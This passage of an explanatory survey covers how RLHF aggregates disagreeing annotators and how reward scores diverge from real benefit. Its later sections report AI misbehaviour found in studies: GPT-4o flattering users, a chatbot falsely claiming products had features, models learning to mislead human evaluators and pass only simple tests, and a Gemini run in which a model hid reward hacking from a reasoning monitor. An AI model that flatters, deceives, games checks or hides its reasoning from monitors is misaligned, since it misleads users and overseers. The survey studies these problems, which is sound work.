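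*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward of whichever group of annotators is doing worst. To find the groups, its algorithm first alternates between assigning each annotator to a group and fitting a reward model to each group. In one test, most of the annotators wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive text and ignored concision. The researchers report that their method served both groups better, on GPT-2 and on a seven-billion-parameter model.

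MaxMin-RLHF proves what it calls an impossibility result. With a single reward model, a group gets less than a model made for that group would give it, and the shortfall has a minimum size that is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. Any single policy leaves some shortfall of this kind when groups want different things, and max–min changes which groups bear it.

A more basic difficulty is deciding who is worst off, because comparisons give no common starting point for different people's rewards, as Shirali and colleagues noted when arguing for the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues set a zero point by measuring each person's gain over a random choice between the two options, but this still assumes that a unit of gain means the same for everyone.

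In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid reward scores by minimising the worst group's DPO loss. The developer adds a label for the annotator's group to each comparison's prompt. Training gives more weight to groups with a higher accumulated loss. On survey data about global opinions, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences between groups.

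A group's loss can also be high because its members disagree, rather than because the model serves them badly. If they split 60–40 on every question, their average loss cannot fall below 0.67 even when the model predicts the split perfectly, whereas the loss for a unanimous group can approach zero. The method may therefore keep giving weight to a group because of its internal disagreement. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the max–min goal may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances that goal against average performance.

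#### Compromises between the two goals

Several other methods fall between the average and max–min. *APPA* (2026) points out that training only on the worst group's reward ignores information from the others and can stall once that group improves. Its method gives every group some weight, with more for groups the model has served poorly, and returns to a plain average as the differences between groups shrink.

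*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses an adjustable welfare formula to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. The paper proves that once the formula puts enough emphasis on the worst-off, the result is the max–min allocation, whatever weights the developer has chosen. A developer who wants to prioritize particular groups must therefore accept less protection for the worst-off.

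Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise average utility subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. In the five-annotator example, if the three value A at 0.1, requiring an expected utility of at least 0.3 for everyone would mean giving A 30% of the time and B 70%. The average would be 0.56, compared with 0.60 for always giving B and 0.53 for max–min.

Much of the conflict disappears if the model can answer different people differently. If the two got A and the three got B, everyone would have a utility of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to models that know which groups a user belongs to. The method achieves the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once from one comparison per person, even when the groups overlap. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number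 of groups, but small groups require more data.

The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, which made it possible to measure utility directly. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the theory's worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's responses. The method also doesn't handle cases where one user's response affects somebody else.

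### What a second question can reveal

With one comparison per person, widespread indifference looks the same as an even split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under certain assumptions about how utilities depend on features of the responses. A developer could then optimize for average welfare, max–min welfare or any other welfare goal.

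The gain comes from linking each person's answers, as in Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO. If people answer the same question twice, independently and with η = 5, their two answers match half the time when they are indifferent and 99% of the time when their utility gap is 1. Real people may remember their first answer, so it is safer to ask about a different pair.

The training method also has to use the links between each person's comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that even with several comparisons per person, the minimum distortion of about η/2 still applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every majority comparison. RLHF and Nash learning are both such rules. Most people may mildly dislike the response with the highest average utility while a few badly need it, and a method that finds this response has to overrule the majority in every comparison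 that includes it.

Other ways of collecting preferences can help too. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal far more than asking them to compare two, and that response times help indicate how strong a preference is. Alipour and Goyal mention asking people for their utilities directly, or asking which responses meet some threshold.

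A developer could distinguish the two cases, in which all 15 comparisons are identical, by asking the three annotators whether they would rather have A for certain or a coin flip between B and C. The coin flip is worth 0.5 to them. Assuming they always choose what they value more, they would take A if they value it at 0.9 and the coin flip if they value A at 0.1. The developer would still learn A's value only relative to each person's own best and worst responses, and not whether getting B matters as much to the three as getting A does to the two.

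## Treating disagreement as noise or as information

A developer who knows which labels came from the same annotator can estimate how much people's preferences vary, using minority votes as information about what some people want. But the developer can also use these records to find annotators whose answers look unreliable and give them less weight, which treats minority votes as errors to correct.

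### Giving unreliable annotators less weight

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair of responses has one true preference, which each annotator records correctly with some probability q, the annotator's *reliability*. Training repeats three steps:

1. For each label, the program estimates the chance w that the label is correct. If p is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded preference, then w = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].
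2. It trains the policy on the recorded preference with weight w and on the opposite preference with weight 1 − w.
3. It sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels.

If an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 but the model gives their choice a probability of only 0.1, w is 0.5, so the program treats the label as equally likely to be right or wrong.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, whose training data comes from 227 annotators. On the AI-judged benchmark AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B won 41.1% of comparisons after training with reweighted DPO, compared with 36.7% after ordinary DPO (both adjusted for length). For Mistral-7B, the figures were 31.8% and 28.8%. The gains were similar with a different AI judge.

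Most annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but a tail had much lower ones. The tail appeared with both models and at every starting value the researchers tried, from 0.80 to 0.99. Cao and colleagues describe these annotators as noisy, based on labels that conflicted with the preferences the model was learning from everybody. Labels from people with consistent but unusual tastes would also conflict with those preferences. MultiPref probably includes such people, since Zhang and colleagues traced most of its disagreements to style or ambiguous prompts.

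Some labels are plainly wrong. In another dataset, a prompt asked for a single number and nothing else. The response labeled as preferred gave the number, then added a string of unrelated problems, some answered incorrectly. The method gave that label a 4% chance of being correct.

The five annotators show how this correction can replace the Borda count with majority rule even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose each starts with an estimated reliability of 0.9, and the program runs on their 15 comparisons until its estimates settle. The careful answer A leads at first, as it does under ordinary DPO. But the two annotators who like A are outnumbered on both pairs that include the blunt answer B, so their estimated reliability falls and B overtakes A. The estimates settle at 1 for the other three annotators and one third for these two, because only their preference for A over the padded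 answer C matches the model's ranking. The program then trains on the opposite of what these two said about B, and the policy gives B almost every time.

#### Why agreement cannot identify an error

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a weight to each comparison instead of each annotator. Training uses a label as given if its weight is 1, ignores it at ½, and reverses it at 0. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, so the method changes only labels that clearly conflict with the model's predictions.

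The researchers reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a set of about 20,000 comparisons, trained policies on the altered data, and measured how often a reward model preferred their responses to those of a policy trained with DPO on the original labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed to 34.5% with 30%. The new method's stayed between 53% and 55%. Its win rate was also 52.8% with no labels reversed, so correcting reversed labels can't explain the whole gain. The method flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the others.

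Random reversals are also easier to handle than a minority view, which follows a pattern. In simulations, the method's error in estimating the direction of people's preferences was about 50% larger when the reversals depended on a feature of the responses than when they were random.

Luo and colleagues point out that their objective has the same value if someone reverses every label and replaces every weight w with 1 − w. The data therefore fit equally well whether most labels are assumed to be right or wrong. The method chooses between these assumptions by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which assumes the labels are mostly right. It then treats a label as "reliable" if it fits the pattern in most of the others.

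A careless annotator and one with a minority view both have a low rate of agreement with the majority, so that rate can't distinguish them. Comparing dissenters with each other is more informative. If two annotators each matched the majority on a third of pairs and dissented independently, they would agree with each other about 56% of the time, but the two who like careful advice agree on every pair. Repeating questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would help too. But people who misread the instructions in the same way also dissent consistently, so someone still has to look at what the dissenters chose and, ideally, ask them why.

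### Keeping the spread of opinion

The simplest way to keep dissent is a *soft label*, the share of annotators who preferred a response. For A against B, the label is 0.4. If s is the share who prefer y to y′, the loss is

−s · log σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) − (1 − s) · log σ( r(y′) − r(y) ).

The soft-label loss for each pair is the average of the ordinary loss over the individual votes. If every pair has the same number of votes, soft labels therefore give the same result as training on each vote separately. The five annotators' votes again put A first. Soft labels preserve the difference between a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote, which majority labels erase, but the reward model still gives each response only one score.

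A policy can learn directly from the proportion of people who chose each answer to a question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to match these proportions on political survey questions. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 after training. A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost some of its ability to write creatively. The model was small, so these results are weak evidence about larger ones.

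#### A range of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, introduced earlier as a response to hidden context, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The chance that y beats y′ is then

Φ( (μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

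Ranges of scores can fit votes that no set of single scores could. Suppose A and C have narrow ranges, with A slightly higher, and B's range extends far above and below both. A then beats C almost every time, and B beats each of them about 60% of the time, as in the annotators' votes. But the ranking depends on which part of the range the developer uses. B comes first if the developer compares means, but last, behind even the padded answer, if the developer compares the bottoms of the ranges. The two annotators who like careful advice also rank B last.

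In the jailbreak experiment, the cautious version scored each response by the first percentile of its range. This brought a large improvement when the reward model used the fixed list of scores. When it used means and standard deviations, the share of prompts on which the harmful response scored higher fell only from 30.5% to 20.3%. These figures measure the reward model's scores, and a chatbot trained on them could behave differently.

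The ranges can also reveal that a dataset mixes different standards. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than uncertainty about each one. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A low share suggests that the model's input is missing something, but doesn't show what. The researchers recommend reading the responses with the widest ranges before deployment.

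#### Choosing whose judgements count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers need to know who disagrees as well as how many people do. The paper's system classifies social media comments as toxic or not. It learned from 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The dataset also recorded the raters' gender, race, politics and other characteristics.

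The system predicts how each individual rater would judge a new comment. A user, such as a moderator, chooses a jury, usually of twelve, by specifying raters' characteristics or naming individual raters. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one and reports the median of those averages. It also shows how often another jury with the same composition would reach a different verdict, and what change in composition would reverse the decision.

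Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for the experiment. Their juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system also predicted jurors' individual ratings better than a standard model trained on combined labels, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

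If a developer applied the same idea to the job offer question, a jury with seven seats for people who like careful advice and five for people who like blunt advice would choose A over B. If the numbers were swapped, it would choose B. Jury learning makes explicit whose judgements count, but whoever fills the seats decides that. The jurors are only predictions, so the people they represent never see the comment and can't object to the vote cast in their name.

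#### Several reward models at once

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models without knowing who the annotators are. They aim for *pairwise calibration*, meaning that for each pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score one response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. Two models would be enough for the five annotators, one with a weight of 0.4 that ranks the responses A, C, B and one with a weight of 0.6 that ranks them B, A, C.

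The reward models need not correspond to real groups. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among X, Y and Z. Half might rank them X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X, so that Y is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y, which makes Y the favourite of half the population. Both populations produce the same pairwise results, so no method can tell them apart using only comparisons that don't record who made them.

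Halpern and colleagues proved that a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard to find, but that a small set can come close. The number of models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error. Their practical method trains one reward model, then trains each further model on the error that remains. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error possible for a single reward model that always picks a winner. For a 60–40 split, such a model has an error of at least 0.16. This minimum is fairly easy to beat, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split. The advantage of several models is that each can be used to train a separate policy, so the split can remain after optimisation.

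A developer could then show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or draw one at random according to its weight. For the five annotators, drawing strongly optimised policies at random would give roughly the same split between A and B as Dierking and colleagues' method does when the developer sets the shares by hand.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with only a limited loss of calibration. The model for the two annotators who like careful advice would be kept, because it disagrees with a random annotator 40% of the time, compared with 27% for the other model. A model for a tiny group whose preferences are the opposite of nearly everyone else's might be removed, because this safeguard against extreme views is again based on agreement with other people.

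#### Stating a view before answering

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) use *group distributional preference optimisation* to train one policy to produce a token for a *belief* and then a response that expresses it. For a question about the European Union's climate policy, the belief might be "very bad job". One part of the loss matches the probabilities of these tokens to the shares of people who hold each belief. The other part applies DPO to the responses, given the belief, so a preference for a critical answer no longer competes with a preference for a favourable one.

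The researchers trained small models on synthetic conversations based on opinion surveys from three countries. With ordinary DPO, the models became better at preferring majority responses and steadily worse at preferring minority ones. With the new method, they became better at both. For Pythia-2.8B and American opinions, the average distance from the survey results was 0.352 with DPO, 0.122 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.068 with the new method. The pattern was the same for Pakistan and South Africa.

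The method needs a list of beliefs and the share of people who hold each one, which most preference datasets do not provide. It also needs a separate model for each population. Yao and colleagues measure success by how closely the model reproduces a population's opinions, but a person who asks for advice may not want an answer drawn at random from public opinion.

#### Different scores for different people

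A *personalised reward model* takes information about the user as an input, so the same response can score highly for one person and poorly for another. Gordon and colleagues make predictions for individual raters in much the same way. A developer rarely has enough comparisons from each user to train a separate model, so these methods must also use information from other people. Halpern and colleagues note that this can require strong assumptions about how people's tastes are related.

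Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, steer a model without a personalised reward model. Their system reads text from a person or group, estimates how strongly it expresses values such as benevolence or fairness, and uses the resulting profile to guide the response. When the researchers grouped people by religion, profiles raised one model's accuracy in predicting survey answers from 44.5% to 57.4%. Estimating the values is difficult. When several language models rated the same texts, their ratings switched between support for a value and opposition to it 48% of the time. Having the models rank texts instead reduced this to 29%.

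### An experiment on preserving disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these choices using the same human ratings. Each of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, with about three raters per pair. An uncensored model wrote the responses, so many were likely to be objectionable.

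Raters differed on about 85% of the pairs, though this counts even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated responses 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These group differences come from a regression on ordered categories, so the percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the ratings themselves.

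The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check, scored the results. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the original models. Every row except the second and third uses the five-point scale.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
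| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each pair | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority rating, and the five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than the two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement provides useful information and that including more perspectives can improve safety.

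The amount of data may explain part of the difference. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but at most 1,761 majority ratings and even fewer pairs with full agreement. The main text describes equalising the amount of data for demographic groups but not for this comparison. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per pair and did almost as well as keeping them all. An average hides who disagreed but keeps some information about how strongly people felt, which may have mattered more here than preserving dissent. The experiment also measured toxicity by a single judge's standard, so it does not show whether the models served dissenting raters better.

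Training on different groups' ratings had smaller effects. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. The emotional awareness scores may partly reflect which group's idea of emotional awareness is closest to the one GPT-4o-mini's scoring reflects.

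Finally, the researchers compared DPO with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used each method to train for both lower toxicity and greater emotional awareness. DPO changed toxicity by −0.159 and emotional awareness by +0.084, while GRPO changed them by −0.020 and +0.029. DPO trained on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction smaller. GRPO's results depend on how developers reward new responses, and one small dataset can't establish that DPO is better in general.

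Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came from only two countries and included too few conservatives, older adults and members of gender minorities. The prompts also covered a single theme.

### The cost of personalisation

Group membership is a poor guide to what an individual wants. Within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the PluriHarms ratings, too, personal traits explained little of the variation. A developer who infers people's preferences from their demographics will often be wrong, but learning preferences from individuals requires collecting much more information about each person.

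Halpern and colleagues also warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. This is one reason they prefer a small set of reward models to one for every user. They cite research finding that a single model told to adopt a group's perspective often gives inconsistent or stereotyped results.

On highly contested or sensitive subjects, they consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, safer than one that mirrors the user or the population. They add that an answer that seems neutral can still frame the question in a biased way, and that frequent refusals make a model less useful.

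Personalisation also can't settle cases where the answer given to one person affects others. A user who asks for help with an attack may rate a detailed answer highly, but the potential victims have a stake in it too. When a moderator removes a comment from a forum, it disappears for readers who found it harmless as well as those who found it toxic. Gordon and colleagues' system can predict thousands of individual judgements of that comment, but it still has to combine them into one verdict.

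## When the score rises and people are not better served

Even if everyone accepted a developer's aggregation rule, a higher reward score would not prove that the model served people better. A reward model can score a response higher than annotators would. Annotators can also like a response when they read it but regret it later, or approve of a response that is wrong. Training tends to widen these gaps because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including responses that the reward model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

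### When the reward model and the annotators disagree

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. Suppose longer answers usually won on other prompts, and the reward model therefore gives the padded answer C a score of 1.75, compared with 1.55 for the careful answer A and 1.24 for the blunt answer B. If all three start equally likely, RLHF raises C's probability from 33% to 41% with β = 1 and to 88% with β = 0.1, although all five annotators prefer A to C.

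In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how such errors build up. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies to raise the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the gold score.

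As optimisation went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score typically rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

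Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Random noise would not explain the fall. If a smaller model's score were the gold score plus noise that varied as much as the gold score, half of every extra point would be a real improvement, and the gold score would keep rising.

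The gold model's labels were always consistent, so a score can go wrong in this way even when annotators all agree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between annotators' labels and what they really want. They also warn that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models of 2022 could not do.

DPO can also train a model past the point where its responses improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's responses to those in the dataset. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so DPO probably learns to overdo other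 things besides padding.

#### Gaming a rubric

A rubric makes the standard explicit but can leave things out. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that about 90% of the criteria in RubricHub, a widely used training dataset, ask for something to be present, and fewer than 9% ask for something to be absent. A model therefore rarely loses points for adding material.

The earlier rubric for the job offer question rewarded weighing both sides, giving a clear recommendation and avoiding padding. A rambling answer that met only the first two criteria would score 80% under either set of weights, the same score as each group's favourite answer. Without the criterion about padding, it would score 100%.

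Ryu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with an ordinary rubric reward. The model soon covered most of the rubric criteria. As training continued, its responses grew longer, and a larger share of their content was unnecessary or false. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubrics, chose the trained model's responses over the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

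Their remedy combines coverage with *precision*, the share of a response's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. To judge necessity, a grader model gives each criterion one credit and divides it among the sentences that address the criterion, so repetition earns little. With equal weights, the reward is

2 · precision · coverage / (precision + coverage).

A response with 90% coverage and 30% precision scores 45%, while one with 80% coverage and 70% precision scores 75%. Training on this kind of reward raised the win rate to 68.0%, with similar coverage and much shorter responses. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

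These win rates come from an AI judge, so they don't directly show what patients or doctors would prefer. The method also measures necessity against the rubric, so a useful sentence about something the rubric's author forgot counts as unnecessary.

A better judge alone would not have been enough. Weak judging was the problem when Wang and colleagues' model learned to claim that it had met its rubric. But Ryu and colleagues cite research by Mahmoud and others in which each criterion was checked well, and judges with the rubric still preferred responses that judges without it rated worse.

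### Approval now and approval later

A reward model could predict annotators' choices perfectly and still lead a policy to please people in ways they come to regret. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

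OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None before release |

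The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal to a weighted total reduces the influence of the others, even if they are unchanged.

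OpenAI put the favourable response from users ahead of its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also said that it had not focused enough on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said that no single default could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

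The update did well in a trial based on users' immediate reactions, but OpenAI judged it unacceptable within days. This does not prove that the users who liked it would have disliked it on reflection. OpenAI did not report asking them again, and some may have kept preferring it.

A result may change if just one annotator changes their mind on reflection. If one of the three annotators who like blunt advice took the job, regretted it and came to prefer the careful answer, A would beat B by three votes to two.

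#### Asking after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated customers to compare immediate approval with later approval. Each customer, played by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had to ask a chatbot about the features of three products, which only the chatbot could see. The customer then bought one product or none. Buying nothing had a value of 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature had a value of −1. For a suitable product, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 gave 0.8.

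When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction, but the average value of their choices fell below zero. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The trained chatbot claimed that two did. If it had told the truth, the customer would probably have bought nothing, for a value of 0, but the false claim could lead to a purchase worth −1.

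In the researchers' alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a model simulates what happens after the decision, and the customer gives a rating only after seeing the simulated outcome. With this method, satisfaction and value rose together. Liang and colleagues argue that this can work even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's claims do not influence the simulated outcome, so raising false hopes does not improve its rating. They found similar benefits for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and in a study with human participants.

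Shopping suits this method because a television either has the required feature or lacks it. For the job offer question, the simulation would have to guess how the job turned out and how that person would feel about it. People might also blame good advice for a bad outcome caused by luck.

### Approval and correctness

Hindsight does not help much if people never find out that an answer was wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Then they asked people to judge whether the models' answers from before and after RLHF were correct.

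The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and they earned more when they were right. They did not know which answers came from a model trained with RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions; judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
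| Passage questions; general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Each passage question had two possible answers, so the evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. Before RLHF, the model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

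The programming result partly reflects how the researchers designed the reward. They had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, and the model naturally learned to pass simple tests. The reward was still a reasonable substitute for hurried evaluators, because its correlation with their verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). People with more time might have caught more of the errors.

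Later experiments found related effects with other kinds of feedback. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, customers gave high ratings to a chatbot that made false claims. In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, factual accuracy fell as rubric coverage rose. Both relied mainly on models as evaluators, so they are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how often people are fooled.

#### Penalising what a model admits

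People who monitor a model can also get a false impression of its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for *reward hacking*, which is earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats a task's purpose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

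Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

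If the number of shortcuts grew as much as those signs did, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, far less than the 61% drop in wording might suggest. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change.

To keep its monitors useful, Google avoids training directly against them, according to its report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz thinks training pressure has not yet seriously damaged this kind of monitoring in practice, but that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons.

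### How far developers can narrow the gaps

Developers can stop training earlier, collect fresh judgements and use better evaluators. There is evidence that each of these helps, though not with every problem.

**Early stopping** can help because the gold score usually rises before it falls, so a policy stopped near the peak is better than the one that training started from. The reward score keeps rising past the peak, so developers need another measure to find the peak, such as new judgements from people. In the shopping experiment, the value of customers' choices fell steadily during training, so stopping early could only have limited the damage. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, though they warned that this could depend on their settings.

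Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data and larger reward models both raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Larger policies gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much this would help. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, the final gold score is higher by b · d · log k than after a single round. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, the gold score would rise by 1.2 with one round and by 4 with four rounds. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

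However, fresh judgements reflect the blind spots of the people who give them. OpenAI thinks thumbs-up ratings from current ChatGPT users probably added to the model's sycophancy.

**Better evaluators** can address errors that people miss. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, rather than for satisfying a stand-in for human evaluators, the models were correct more often and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But this requires a way to check correctness during training. Without one, researchers have tried using other models to help evaluators by dividing up tasks, writing test cases, criticising answers or debating them. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of this research had not tested whether such help let evaluators catch subtle, misleading errors.

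Automatic detectors that work on artificial examples may not work on real ones either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with RLHF.

A full set of tests can show whether a program works, but no such tests exist for advice about whether to accept a job. A developer who wants a better evaluator of that advice also has to decide whose idea of good advice to use.

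## Why a high reward score is not consent

Suppose a developer closed all of these gaps, so that its reward model predicted people's judgements perfectly, people still approved of the responses a year later, and the responses were correct. A high score would then be good evidence that the language model serves people well, but it would not show that anyone had given permission for anything. A language model affects everyone whose options or interests it changes, and many of them have never rated a response, used the model or heard of it.

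Developers don't always need permission to decide how a model behaves, and they may have other good grounds for their decisions. But they have to argue for those grounds directly, and can't rely on a high reward score as proof that people have agreed.

### What consent requires

Consent changes what other people may do. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes the relevant kind, *permissive consent*, as releasing people from duties. For example, everyone has a duty not to drive someone else's car, but the owner can release one friend from that duty for one afternoon.

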